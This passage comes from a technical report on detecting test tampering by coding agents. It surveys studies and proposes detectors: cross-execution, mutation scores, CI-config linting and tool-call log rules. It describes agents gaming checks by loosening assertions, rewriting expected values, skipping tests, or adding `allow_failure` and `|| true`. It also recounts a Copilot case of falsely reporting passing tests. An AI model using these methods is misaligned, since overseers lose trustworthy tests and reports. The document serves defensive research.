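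That figure greatly overstates the problem, because the software searched only the added lines of each diff. A one-line edit to a file full of good assertions could count as having none. Among newly created files, where the diff contains everything, the share rated strong ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Milanese and colleagues, who parsed whole test methods in Java, found that only 6.4% of the tests added by agents had no assertion of their own, compared with 10.6% of those added by people. The pull requests in Banik and colleagues' study also date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

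The scale is too coarse to detect tampering in the shop's test. Both `== 1299.00` and `> 0` compare a value, so an agent could replace the first with the second and the assertion would still be in the strong category. A detector needs to apply the finer ranking to the same test before and after the edit.

Agents also seem to add mocks more often than other committers do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 169,361 commits that changed tests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, and other committers in 26%. The researchers identified mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and this method was correct for 94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand. But the comparison pools many projects, and Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in mock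 use within the same Java projects.

A tampering detector should check whether a mock replaces the function under test, rather than count mocks, because most mocks replace something the test is not about. This is often easy to check in Python, where a call such as `patch("shop.parse_price")` names the target.

### Assertions that never run

The edit in the table that adds a condition leaves the original assertion intact, but the program never reaches it. Researchers call a test that passes without running its assertion a rotten green test, where "green" is the color test runners traditionally use to show a pass.

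RTj, a tool by Martinez and colleagues, finds every assertion and helper call in the syntax tree, runs the tests while recording which lines execute, and reports passing tests with an assertion that did not run. It found 427 of these "rotten" tests in 26 of 67 popular Java projects. In 253 of them, the assertion depended on a condition. Another 110 had other causes, such as a loop over a list that was always empty.

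*Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) found 294 rotten tests among 19,905 tests (1.5%) written in the language Pharo, and some had gone unnoticed for at least five years. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) found that some rotten tests in Pharo and Python were hiding real bugs. People wrote all the rotten tests in both studies, apparently by mistake.

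A detector should therefore flag only an assertion that ran before the edit and does not run after it. Even this rule needs exceptions. For example, one Java test that RTj reported has separate assertions for Java 9 and for other versions, so only one set can run at a time.

An agent can also stop an assertion from running without touching the test file. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) examines a repair tool that only removes or bypasses code. In one project, a test read a field called "priority" only if the field was present, and it crashed during the read. The tool deleted the line of the program that added the field, so the test skipped the read and passed. A detector that compares test files would miss this change unless it also recorded which test lines execute.

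### The cross-execution check

Another approach is to run the tests rather than examine their wording. Let C0 and C1 be the code before and after the agent's change, and T0 and T1 the tests before and after. The session starts with T0 failing on C0 and ends with T1 passing on C1. The detector runs the two remaining combinations, T0 on C1 and T1 on C0.

| T0 on C1 | T1 on C0 | What the agent did in the shop | Meaning |
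|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Repaired `parse_price` and added an assertion for "12,500.00" | The code satisfies the old test, and the new test still catches the fault |
| Pass | Pass | Loosened the assertion to `> 0`, later repaired the function, and left the loose assertion in place | The code works, but the test would miss the same fault if it came back |
| Fail | Pass | Left the function alone and changed the expected value to 1.0 | The fault remains and the test no longer detects it |
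| Fail | Fail | Switched the function and the test to decimal commas, as asked | The behaviour and the test changed together |

C0 contains the fault that made T0 fail. If T1 passes on C0, the edit has weakened the test by definition, because a faulty program that failed before the edit now passes. This holds however the agent weakened the test, whether through mocks, conditions, caught exceptions or loose comparisons. It also holds for snapshots if the detector treats them as part of the tests.

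When the agent has edited only the tests, C0 and C1 are identical, and T0 is already known to fail and T1 to pass. The extra runs are informative only when the agent has also changed the code.

The detector must also check why a test fails. Pinto and colleagues separate failed assertions from crashes and from failures caused by a missing class or method. Suppose an agent renames `parse_price` to `read_price` and loosens the assertion. The edited test (T1) then fails on the original code (C0) only because `read_price` does not exist there. If the detector counted that failure as catching the fault, it would miss the weakened assertion, so it should treat failures caused by a missing name as no result.

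If the old tests (T0) fail on the new code (C1) and the new tests (T1) fail on the old code (C0), the agent may still have tampered with the tests. For example, it could make the function return 0.0 for any text with a comma and change the expected value to 0.0. This would produce the same two failures as a legitimate move to decimal commas.

The check works differently if T0 passed at the start and the agent's own change broke it. Suppose `parse_price` was correct in C0 and an agent introduced the fault while trying to make it faster. A test loosened to `> 0` passes on both versions, so it no longer detects the fault. A test with the expected value 1.0 fails on C0, but only because it rejects the correct answer.

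### When the test is wrong

The argument about T1 and C0 assumes that C0 is faulty. Suppose instead that `parse_price` worked all along and a developer had mistyped the expected value as 1229.00. If an agent corrects it to 1299.00, T0 fails on C1 and T1 passes on C0, just as they would if the agent had tampered with the test. Ginelli and colleagues give a real example of a developer fixing a failing test of a vehicle report by changing the expected speed from 10 to 0. Which speed is right depends on what the task description, the documentation or a responsible person says the program should do (the specification), so running the tests cannot show it.

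In research, *test repair* means updating a test after the code has changed. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) defines a repaired test as one that passes on the new code while preserving the original test's intent. Software can check the first condition by running the test, but the second requires a judgement about what the test was for.

*Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice* (Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2017) examined test failures in the CI history of 61 Java projects. Excluding flaky failures, 74% came from bugs in the program and 26% from incorrect or obsolete tests. If an agent's failures were similar, editing the test would be the right response about a quarter of the time. But the researchers classified failures by how developers resolved them, so a developer who hid a bug by changing a test would have counted as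 correcting the test.

Daniel, Jagannath and colleagues built ReAssert, a tool that suggests changes to make a failing test pass, such as replacing a literal value or using a different assertion method. These suggestions are legitimate because they are for cases where a developer has already decided that the test is at fault. An agent that makes the same change without establishing this lacks that justification. Opportunities for such edits are common. In Ginelli and colleagues' sample of 949 builds with a single failed assertion, 842 failed because a value differed from the expected one.

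Expected exceptions can also change for good reasons. *Automated Test Case Repair Using Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which developers changed the type of exception that a program raises, so the test had to name the new type. Replacing one specific type with another makes the assertion neither stronger nor weaker, but replacing it with a general type that matches any exception weakens it, because the test would then pass whichever exception the program raised.

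A loosened assertion is more suspicious in a bug fix than in a feature change, because fixing a bug usually leads to more checking. *Back to the Future!* (2023) examined how developers changed tests when they fixed bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults. The developers added new tests in 63% of cases, improved existing tests in 21%, and added assertions in 14%.

Developers also don't typically repair a test by changing only its expected value. Pinto and colleagues studied 5,111 modified tests, of which 1,121 were repairs of tests that had failed on the new code. These repairs often changed method calls or their parameters, and the researchers concluded that tools that alter only assertions would be of limited use. This is some reason for a detector to examine edits that change only an assertion, but the evidence comes from six Java programs, all from 2012 or earlier.

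### Planting faults to measure the loss

Cross-execution tests the new assertion against one faulty program, C0. Mutation testing, which produces the mutation score, uses many faulty programs. A tool copies the code repeatedly, puts one small fault in each copy, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on every copy.

Parsai, Murgia and colleagues (2015), in *Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring*, proposed comparing the mutation score before and after an edit to the tests, with the code held fixed. They demonstrated this on a small payroll program. The original test required a manager's pay to be at least 2,500, but a copying mistake in the edited version lowered the minimum to 1,500. All tests still passed and still executed every statement and branch in the program. The tool planted two faults. The old tests caught one and the new tests caught neither,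 so the score fell from 50% to 0%.

The same calculation works for the shop if the agent repairs `parse_price` but leaves the assertion loosened to `> 0`. The tool plants five faults in the repaired function:

| Planted fault | Result for "1,299.00" | `== 1299.00` | `> 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the comma in | Crash | Caught | Caught |
| Keeps only the text before the comma | 1.0 | Caught | Missed |
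| Keeps only the text after the comma | 299.0 | Caught | Missed |
| Reverses the sign | −1299.0 | Caught | Caught |
| Drops the cents | 1299 | Missed | Missed |
| **Mutation score** | | **80%** | **40%** |

Both assertions miss the last fault because the example price has no cents. A score below 100% is normal, and only the drop from 80% to 40% points to a weakened test.

Mutation testing can compare the old and new tests only on a version of the code that passes both. It therefore can't be used when the agent leaves the function broken and changes the expected value to 1.0, which is the simplest tampering, because the old test fails before the tool plants any faults. Scoring the new test alone would be misleading, because it would catch every planted fault that changes the result from 1.0 and so look strict. Cross-execution is the better check for that edit, while mutation testing is more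 useful for tests that passed all along and that the agent loosened while making other changes.

Parsai and colleagues also point out that one test can hide the weakening of another. If the price suite has a second test for "2,450.00", it catches the same four faults, and the suite's score stays at 80% after the agent loosens the first test. Recording which test catches which fault solves this. In their trial on a real project, Codec, the number of faults caught did not change after a series of edits that reorganised its tests. They took this as evidence that the edits were sound, but one project is not enough to show how often the method raises false alarms. Human developers also sometimes lower the score for no obvious reason, as the deletions in DelTest showed.

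Computing time is the main obstacle to running this comparison on every change. If a test suite takes two minutes and the tool plants 300 faults, scoring the old and new tests takes 20 hours. A detector can avoid most of this by running only the edited tests and planting faults only in the functions they execute. With 40 faults and a test that takes half a second, the comparison takes 40 seconds, plus any time to build each copy.

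### How often the old tests can reveal anything

A fault planted in a line that no test executes will survive both before and after an edit, so the mutation score cannot fall. Cross-execution has a similar limitation, because T0 passing on C1 provides no evidence about changed lines that T0 never runs.

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 4,882 pull requests by coding agents and could measure coverage for 213 merged ones in Java and 1,664 in Python. Where the agent had changed tests, they restored the old tests and ran them on the new code, which is the T0-on-C1 half of the cross-execution check.

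| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests execute | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Same figure for the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Pull requests with every changed line executed | 34.3% | – |
| Pull requests with no changed line executed | – | 64.8% |

In almost two-thirds of the Python pull requests, the old tests could not show whether the new code worked. This is less of a problem when a task starts with a failing test, as in the shop, because that test normally runs the faulty code. It is worst when an agent adds a feature and writes the only tests for it, because there is no earlier test to run.

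In pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' own tests raised coverage of the changed lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. Error-handling code remained the least tested. Even with the agents' tests, 86% of the new lines in Java try-catch blocks and 81% of those in Python try-except blocks were not executed by any test. An agent that hides a failure by catching an exception in the program rather than in the test will therefore often be changing lines that neither cross-execution nor a mutation score can assess.

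## Changes to CI settings, coverage rules and test-runner files

An agent can get a passing build without changing `parse_price` or any of its 12 tests by editing the files that control which tests run and what counts as a failure. Comparing old and new assertions won't reveal this, because the assertions are the same.

### How a build passes while a test fails

Suppose the shop keeps its repository on GitLab, a platform that stores code and also runs CI. GitLab takes its instructions from a file called `.gitlab-ci.yml`, which splits the build into jobs. This is the shop's test job:

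```yaml
unit_tests:
  stage: test
  script:
    - pytest --cov=shop
```

The `script` line starts pytest and measures how much of the shop's code the tests execute. When pytest finishes, it returns an exit code, which is zero if everything passed and another number if a test failed. A nonzero code fails the job, and a failed job fails the build. An agent can interrupt this chain at several points:

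| Change | File and field | Example | What the build log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job allowed to fail | `allow_failure` in `.gitlab-ci.yml` | `allow_failure: true` | 1 failed, 11 passed |
| Ignored exit code | `script` in `.gitlab-ci.yml` | pytest, then a command that always succeeds | 1 failed, 11 passed |
| Automatic retries | `retry` in `.gitlab-ci.yml` | `retry: 2` | A separate log for each attempt |
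| Narrower selection of tests | `addopts` in `pytest.ini`, or the `script` line | `-k "not thousands"` | 11 passed, 1 deselected |
| Lower coverage threshold | `fail_under` in `.coveragerc` | 70 instead of 80 | Coverage below the old threshold |
| Excluded files | `omit` in `.coveragerc` | `shop/giftcards.py` | No coverage figure for that file |
| Changed runner configuration | `conftest.py`, which pytest loads automatically | A function that turns failures into passes | 12 passed |

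The usual way to ignore a command's exit code is to add `|| true`, as in `pytest --cov=shop || true`, which makes the line succeed even if pytest fails. GitLab displays a warning beside a job that failed under `allow_failure`, but not beside one whose script discarded the exit code. GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, keeps its settings in workflow files in `.github/workflows`. Its nearest equivalent of `allow_failure` is `continue-on-error`.

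Retries hide faults that appear only sometimes. If a real bug makes a test fail in half of all runs, a job with two retries fails only when all three attempts fail, which happens one time in eight. Retries would not hide the broken `parse_price`, because it returns 1.0 every time.

The coverage settings control a separate check that fails the build if the tests execute too little of the code. Suppose the tests execute 820 of the shop's 1,000 lines (82%) and the threshold is 80%. If an agent adds a 100-line gift-card module with no tests, coverage falls to 820 of 1,100 lines (about 75%) and the build fails. The agent can make it pass again by lowering the threshold to 70%, or by excluding the new module from the coverage calculation, which returns the reported figure to 82%.

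In the first two rows of the table, the log contradicts the result of the build. A detector can therefore flag any passing build with one or more failing tests in its log. CI-Odor's rule would miss both cases because the failing test is still in the log. Such contradictions are not rare in human developers' builds. *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on the CI service Travis CI in which the outcome was misleading for 9% of builds on average.

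The edit in the last row does not show up in the log, because the function in `conftest.py` changes the results before pytest prints them. A detector has to examine the file itself to find the edit.

### Finding the setting with a linter

A linter checks files for suspicious patterns without running them. The group behind CI-Odor also built one for GitLab's CI files, which Vassallo, Proksch and colleagues (2020), in *Configuration Smells in Continuous Delivery Pipelines*, call CD-Linter. It parses `.gitlab-ci.yml` into a list of jobs and records each job's stage, its script lines and the values of fields such as `allow_failure`, `retry` and `when`. It then applies four rules:

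- "Fake Success" flags any job with `allow_failure: true`, apart from two kinds of security scan for which GitLab's own templates set it.
- "Retry Failure" flags any job with a positive `retry` value.
- "Manual Execution" flags `when: manual`, which leaves a job waiting until a person starts it, unless the job deploys the software.
- "Fuzzy Version" flags outside libraries for which the project does not fix an exact version.

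The researchers ran CD-Linter on 5,312 open-source GitLab projects, which took 74 seconds. Two of them judged a sample of 868 reports and agreed with 751, a precision of 87%. In another 100 projects, they found 90 problems by hand, and the tool had found 85 of these (94%). Of the 117 false alarms, 107 were about library versions, which are unrelated to tampering. All 213 Fake Success reports and all 57 Retry Failure reports in the sample were correct.

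"Correct" here means only that the setting was in the file. Vassallo and colleagues point out that developers may have a valid reason for the setting, so the perfect score does not measure precision in detecting tampering.

CD-Linter also examines one version of a project at a time. A tampering detector would parse the settings before and after the agent's session and report only the changes. It would need to include templates, because a GitLab job can inherit `allow_failure` from a template without the field appearing in the project's own file. It would also need more rules. CD-Linter's Fake Success rule checks only the `allow_failure` field, so it misses `|| true` in a script line, and CD-Linter does not read `pytest.ini`, `.coveragerc` or `conftest.py`.

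Linters for GitHub Actions have a similar gap. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors for 19 bad patterns in workflow files, none of which covers ignored failures. Two would catch some narrowing of the tests, because they flag projects that test on only one operating system or one version of a language, which is what remains if an agent removes the one that fails. Another rule recommends adding path filters so that tests don't run when only unrelated files change. A filter that is too broad can hide failures, because it also stops tests from running when they should.

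In their approach, a person describes each pattern in plain English and a language model decides whether a workflow matches the description. Adding a check for ignored failures would take a few sentences, though the researchers did not test how well the models handle new patterns. On 46 workflows, a conventional linter scored 87.8% and the model Jev 1.13 scored 76.4% on F1, which combines precision with the true-positive rate. Two of the models also changed more than 3% of their answers after edits that should have made no difference. An ordinary rule therefore seems better for a fixed field such as `continue-on-error`. A model may be more useful for shell scripts, which can discard an exit code in too many ways to list.

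### The same line as deliberate policy

Vassallo and colleagues reported 145 of these settings to the projects that used them and followed the responses for six months to find out whether developers cared. Of these reports, 27 were about Fake Success, and about 19 of those projects responded. Among the projects that responded, 37% removed the setting, 47% (nine projects) rejected the report, and another 10% accepted it but had not yet removed the setting. These percentages are rough because so few projects responded.

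Several maintainers who rejected a report agreed that it was accurate but kept the setting. Some wanted to let non-essential jobs fail, such as checks for outdated libraries, code-style analysis, or outside tools that break for unknown reasons. Others had unfinished jobs that should not block anyone yet. One was following GitLab's advice for security scans.

All these reasons concern jobs other than the project's main tests. `allow_failure: true` is probably policy on a job that looks for outdated libraries. The same line on the shop's `unit_tests` job needs an explanation, especially if it first appears while a test is failing. A detector can tell these jobs apart by their script lines. Nobody has measured how many false alarms that would prevent, but some filter is necessary because Fake Success occurred 633 times in the GitLab projects and affected 5.4% of them.

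Maintainers were more receptive to fixes for plain mistakes. In *Use and Misuse of Continuous Integration Features*, Gallaba and McIntosh examined 9,312 open-source projects that used Travis CI and found misuse in 894 of them (9.6%). They looked for four patterns: piping downloaded scripts straight into an interpreter, bypassing security checks, using irrelevant settings, and putting commands in the wrong phase of the build. They sent projects 174 automatic corrections, and developers accepted 36 of the 49 that received a response. None of the four patterns involves ignoring a failure, so the 9.6% does not measure how often people do that. The study also found that most CI files rarely change after they are created, so any edit to one is worth checking.

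Developers disagree about how much several of these practices matter. Zampetti, Vassallo and colleagues, in *An Empirical Characterization of Bad Practices in Continuous Integration*, compiled a catalogue of 79 bad practices from interviews with 13 experts and more than 2,300 posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. They then asked 26 developers how relevant each one was. Six of the practices correspond to changes that an agent could make:

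| Practice | Agreed that it was relevant | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The build succeeds although a task failed | 64% | 28% |
| Stages of the build are skipped arbitrarily | 46% | 46% |
| The CI server runs a badly chosen subset of the tests | 40% | 28% |
| Coverage thresholds are fixed at the level of earlier builds | 30% | 35% |
| Coverage thresholds are too high | 25% | 46% |
| Failed tests run again in the same build | 20% | 52% |

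The rest were neutral. Zampetti and colleagues describe skipping stages as something developers do just to make a failing build pass. That sounds much like tampering, but the respondents split evenly on it. Only ignored failures had a clear majority. The exact percentages mean little with so few respondents, but a detector that gave a new `retry` line the same weight as an ignored failure would contradict most respondents' views.

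### Failing checks that people work around

The most common way around a coverage rule is to ignore the failing check rather than change the rule. In *Running a Red Light*, Sterk, Wessel and colleagues (2024) surveyed developers whose projects use Codecov, a service that can fail a pull request if coverage drops. Of the 278 who completed the survey, more than 80% at least sometimes ignored a failing coverage check. Common reasons were that the drop was trivial, the cause lay outside the pull request, an urgent fix mattered more, or the code was hard to test.

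An agent that lowers `fail_under` from 80 to 70 makes a failing coverage check pass and loosens it for every later change, whereas a developer who merges despite the failure leaves it on record. Loosening a rule can still be good practice. Sterk and colleagues recommend a tolerance so that only larger drops in coverage fail the check, and two maintainers said they would tell a contributor how to exclude a line or file if the exception was justified. A tolerance of one percentage point fits that advice, but a threshold just below the coverage of the agent's own change is harder to explain.

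Codecov can also report coverage for only the lines that a pull request changes. In the gift-card example, this figure is 0% because no test executes the new module. Lowering the overall threshold doesn't change the figure, but excluding the module from coverage would still hide the missing tests, so a detector should treat new exclusions separately from lower thresholds.

Rerunning a failed build changes no files. *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020) found that developers had manually restarted at least 1.72% of 3.29 million builds recorded over ten weeks. Of the restarted builds, 48% had failed and 31% had stopped with an error, mostly because of tests, network problems or time limits. Travis CI overwrote the first result after each restart, so the researchers had to save every build as it happened and compare start times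 later. GitHub Actions keeps earlier attempts but returns only the last one by default, so a detector has to request the others to check whether they failed.

Restarting a failed run can be reasonable, because many failures are unrelated to the code. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues analysed 30.9 million GitHub Actions runs from February to September 2026 and found that 41.8% of failing streaks (unbroken series of failures of the same workflow) ended without any change to the repository. In a sample of 100 streaks, those that ended this way were mostly due to network problems or an outside service.

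When a new commit did end a streak of failures, it changed the failing workflow's own file more than three times as often as commits between two successful runs, which did so 2.8% of the time. A rule that flags any commit that edits a CI file and turns a failing build into a passing one would therefore also flag people repairing a broken workflow. The rule becomes more useful if it also requires that a test was failing beforehand and that the edit affects whether that test runs or counts.

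Of the 1,270 Travis CI projects studied in *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019), 85% had at least one broken build that took more than four days to fix. Developers use "CI theater" to mean using CI without the habits that make it useful. Average coverage was 78% among the 51 projects with coverage data, but one project had only 4%, so a passing build there was weak evidence that the code worked, even without tampering.

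### How often agents change CI files

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 8,031 pull requests in which one of five coding agents changed a YAML file, the text format that most CI services use for their settings. Of 711,923 file changes by agents, 23,161 (3.25%) were to YAML files. Only 7,817 (1.1%) were to CI settings, although the abstract gives 3.25% as the share for CI files. Of the changes to CI settings, 97% were for GitHub Actions. Agents changed CI settings in 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests (7.1%).

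Coding agents appear to change CI settings about as often as people do. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with human ones from the same projects and authors. They found CI changes in 6.1% of the 213 merged agent pull requests they classified and 7.2% of the 221 human ones. An edit to a CI file is therefore no more suspicious merely because an agent made it.

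If agents often loosened CI settings to get past failures, builds might pass more often after such changes. Ghaleb compared 99,930 workflow runs and found that 75.6% succeeded when the pull request changed GitHub Actions settings and 74.9% when it did not, a difference small enough to be chance. Three of the agents did better when they changed the settings:

| Agent | Success without CI changes | Success with CI changes |
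|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 68.8% | 74.8% |
| Cursor | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| Devin | 81.3% | 83.2% |

Ghaleb suggests that agents may take more care with these changes, test them more thoroughly, or make simpler ones. Loosening checks or repairing broken workflows would also raise the success rate. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because Ghaleb counted a run as successful if it passed and did not examine whether the edits had weakened any checks. The lack of an overall difference doesn't rule out tampering either, because a few builds with loosened checks would barely change an average over so many runs.

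The two studies also rank the agents differently. OpenAI Codex had the lowest success rate in Ghaleb's data, at 64%, and Cursor was near the top. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) reports nearly the reverse, with Copilot and Codex generally doing well and Cursor and Claude failing more often. Much stronger models have since replaced the 2025 agents in Ghaleb's data.

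### Merging without checks or review

An agent does not need to change a check that nobody enforces. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied agents' pull requests that the same developer requested and merged. They separated core developers, who contribute the most to a project, from peripheral ones.

| State of the CI checks at merge | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
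|---|---|---|
| All passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| No checks ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Cynthia and colleagues describe a case where a peripheral developer asked Copilot to migrate a set of interface tests. The first attempt failed in CI. After a second attempt, Copilot said that all tests were now passing, but the build failed again. After more failures, the agent changed the tests to match how the component behaved, and the build passed. The developer then merged the work with two other checks still failing. Changing the tests was part of the task, so this may all have been legitimate, but the CI result was enough to show that Copilot's report of passing tests was false.

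That comparison works only if the agent has not also changed CI. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) point out in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* that a pull request that edits a workflow can alter the check that is supposed to approve it. A pass is then not independent evidence that the code works. They studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both the program and its infrastructure, including CI files, container settings and deployment scripts. These pull requests made up about 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests in each of two collections, and more than 70% of those that changed both program and infrastructure changed CI files.

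In matched samples from the two collections, 43.1% and 56.2% of these mixed pull requests by agents were merged without a comment or review from anyone but their author. Half of the unreviewed ones were merged within about 30 minutes. For comparable human pull requests, available in only one of the collections, the figure was 19.0%. The higher agent figure is based on only 80 pull requests. Mixing in infrastructure was associated with more review in one collection and less in the other.

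Among outside contributors with no right to change the repository directly, 82.7% of human pull requests received a review, compared with 63.6% of agents' pull requests. Maintainers merging their own agents' work therefore does not fully explain the lack of review. Like Ghaleb's study and that of Cynthia and colleagues, this work counts changes and their outcomes. None of the three establishes that an agent tampered with anything, but they show that a loosened CI setting could often have reached the main branch without a second person seeing it.

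Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects require a human other than the author to approve any change to workflow and deployment folders, and that they disable automatic merging for those changes. GitHub can enforce this by folder. To guard against test tampering, these rules should also cover `pytest.ini`, `.coveragerc` and `conftest.py`, which usually sit elsewhere in the repository and can suppress a test just as effectively.

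A detector can also apply the idea behind cross-execution to the settings by restoring the CI and test-runner files from before the agent's session, keeping the agent's finished code and tests, and running the build again. If the build passes under the new settings and fails under the old ones, the settings change made the difference. This works for every row of the first table except retries, where one extra run may pass or fail by luck. As with cross-execution, some changes the user asked for will look suspicious, such as a move to a newer version of Python when the new code does not run on the old one.

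## The order of events in the tool-call log

The checks described so far compare a repository before and after a session. The tool-call log records what happened in between, including steps the agent later reversed. If the agent skips `test_thousands_separator`, sees the suite pass, then restores the test and repairs `parse_price`, the final diff contains only the repair.

The log also contains the files the agent opened and the output it received, so a detector can tell what the agent had seen before it made an edit. When the price test fails, pytest prints that the function returned 1.0 where the test expected 1299.0. If the agent then writes 1.0 into the test, the new expected value almost certainly came from the faulty function.

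### From tool calls to typed events

Raw logs are hard to search because agents use different tools for the same job. The tools depend on the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, wrote a parser that uses fixed rules to translate tool calls into common types, and applied it to 143,209 sessions by 117 models. A tampering detector can do the same in four steps:

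1. Pair each tool call with its output, and split any command that does several things, such as editing a file and then running the tests.
2. Label each part as a read, an edit, a test run or something else.
3. Label the file as code, test or test settings, usually from its path. Badertdinov and Golubev's parser counts `conftest.py` as a test file, but a tampering detector should label it as settings because it can hide failures across the whole suite.
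4. For each test run, record which tests passed and failed, or "unknown" if the output is cut off.

| Tool call | Typed event |
|---|---|
| `cat shop/prices.py` | Read code |
| `sed -n '1,40p' tests/test_prices.py` | Read test |
| `sed -i 's/== 1299.00/== 1.0/' tests/test_prices.py` | Edit test |
| A Python script that rewrites `tests/test_prices.py` | Edit test |
| `pytest tests/test_prices.py` | Run tests: 1 failed, 11 passed |

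The second and third rows both use `sed`, the second to print lines and the third to change them. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), which sorts agents' actions in a similar way, lists `sed` among the commands that modify files. But in one harness, Claude Opus 5 did 57.7% of its file reading with `sed -n`, so a parser that classified commands by name alone would count many reads as edits.

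Scripts are a bigger problem. With OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 made 54.6% of its recognised edits through Python scripts and only 30.9% with the editing tool. With Claude Code, Opus 4.7 used the editing tool for 92.4%. A detector that watched only the editing tool would catch most of the recognised edits in Claude Code but miss most of those in Codex.

Badertdinov and Golubev checked their parser on 500 events against labels that at least five of six language models agreed on. The parser matched these labels for 82.4% of operations, 77.0% of file roles and 68.8% of edit types. It got all four main labels right for 77.5% of events. If errors were independent across events, a rule that relies on three events would have all three labeled correctly less than half the time. The sample was stratified, so the parser may do better on a typical log, but these error rates are too high for a detector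 used to accuse an agent of tampering.

An operator who controls the harness can avoid much of this guesswork by saving a copy of the repository after every tool call. Comparing successive copies shows which files changed, whatever tool or script changed them. The operator can also have pytest write its results to a file by test name. This helps because a passing run with pytest's quiet option prints a count but no test names, and Opus 5 used that option in 99.8% of its test runs, compared with 22.7% for Opus 4.6.

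### The fail, edit, pass pattern

Once the log consists of typed events, a detector can look for a test that fails, then passes after the agent has edited the test but not the code. To state this as a rule, take a test *t* that existed before the session, and two consecutive runs of it, F and P. The rule matches if

fail(*t*, F) ∧ pass(*t*, P) ∧ test_edit(F, P) ∧ ¬code_edit(F, P)

The rule applies when a test *t* fails in run F and passes in a later run P, and between the two runs the agent edits the file that contains *t*, or a helper or snapshot that *t* uses, without changing any program code that *t* executes. Edits to other parts of the program are ignored because otherwise an agent could avoid the rule by changing an unrelated line.

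The restriction to existing tests matters because agents often write new ones. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) has a separate category for actions that create a test to confirm a reported bug. An agent may need several attempts to get such a test right, and correcting it doesn't weaken any test the project already had.

The two runs must be consecutive runs of *t*, but other events can come between them. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working in a code editor, agents ran a terminal command immediately after only 8.0% of edits and went back to reading a file after 55.9%. A rule that looked for a failure, an edit and a pass in three adjacent events would therefore miss most cases.

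Editing files and testing again after a failed test run is routine. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) found that two models did this 77% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and its training. The edits included changes to code, tests and other files. It is unusual for the agent to change the test and leave the code alone.

Here is a log that matches the rule. The user wrote: "Prices over $1,000 come out wrong. Make `test_thousands_separator` pass."

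| Step | What the agent did | Typed event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the price suite | Run tests: 1 failed, 11 passed |
| 2 | Opened `tests/test_prices.py` | Read test |
| 3 | Changed the expected value from 1299.00 to 1.0 | Edit test |
| 4 | Ran the price suite | Run tests: 12 passed |
| 5 | Reported that all the price tests now pass | Final report |

F is step 1 and P is step 4. The only edit between them is to the test, so the rule matches.

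In another session, the user wrote: "We're moving to Germany. Make `parse_price` read the comma as a decimal separator, and update the tests."

| Step | What the agent did | Typed event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened `shop/prices.py` | Read code |
| 2 | Searched for code that calls `parse_price` | Read code |
| 3 | Changed the function to accept decimal commas | Edit code |
| 4 | Ran the price suite | Run tests: 1 failed, 11 passed |
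| 5 | Opened `tests/test_prices.py` | Read test |
| 6 | Changed the input to "1.299,00" and added an assertion for "12,50" | Edit test |
| 7 | Ran the price suite | Run tests: 12 passed |
| 8 | Reported the new format and the change to the test | Final report |

The rule matches here too. F is step 4, P is step 7, and the edit to the function came before both.

Starting from the first failure in the session would let any work on the code before the test change excuse the agent. This would excuse an agent that tried to repair the function, failed and then changed the test, which is a likely route to tampering.

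The rule needs other checks alongside it. It doesn't match if the agent deletes or skips the test, because the test never passes in P. It also doesn't match if the agent edits both the test and the code between the two runs, even if the code edit achieves nothing. The cross-execution check covers that case by running the old test on the new code. A flaky test can match by chance, so the detector should restore the version from F and rerun the test a few times before raising an alarm.

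### Telling the two logs apart

Four features separate the bug-fix session from the decimal-comma session:

| Feature | Bug fix | Decimal commas |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task authorise the new behaviour? | No, the user said that the prices were wrong | Yes, the user asked for it |
| Did the agent investigate the code first? | No, it opened only the test | Yes, it read the function and looked for callers |
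| Was the edit limited to the failing line? | Yes, it changed one number | No, it also added an assertion |
| Did the final report disclose the edit? | No | Yes |

The first feature matters most, because permission is part of the definition of tampering. A clear rule in the instructions also changes what agents do. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) examined three open-weight models that could look up existing solutions to benchmark tasks. When the standard instructions neither allowed nor forbade this, the models attempted it in 55.5% to 91.0% of runs. When the instructions forbade it, they attempted it in 0.9% to 14.2%.

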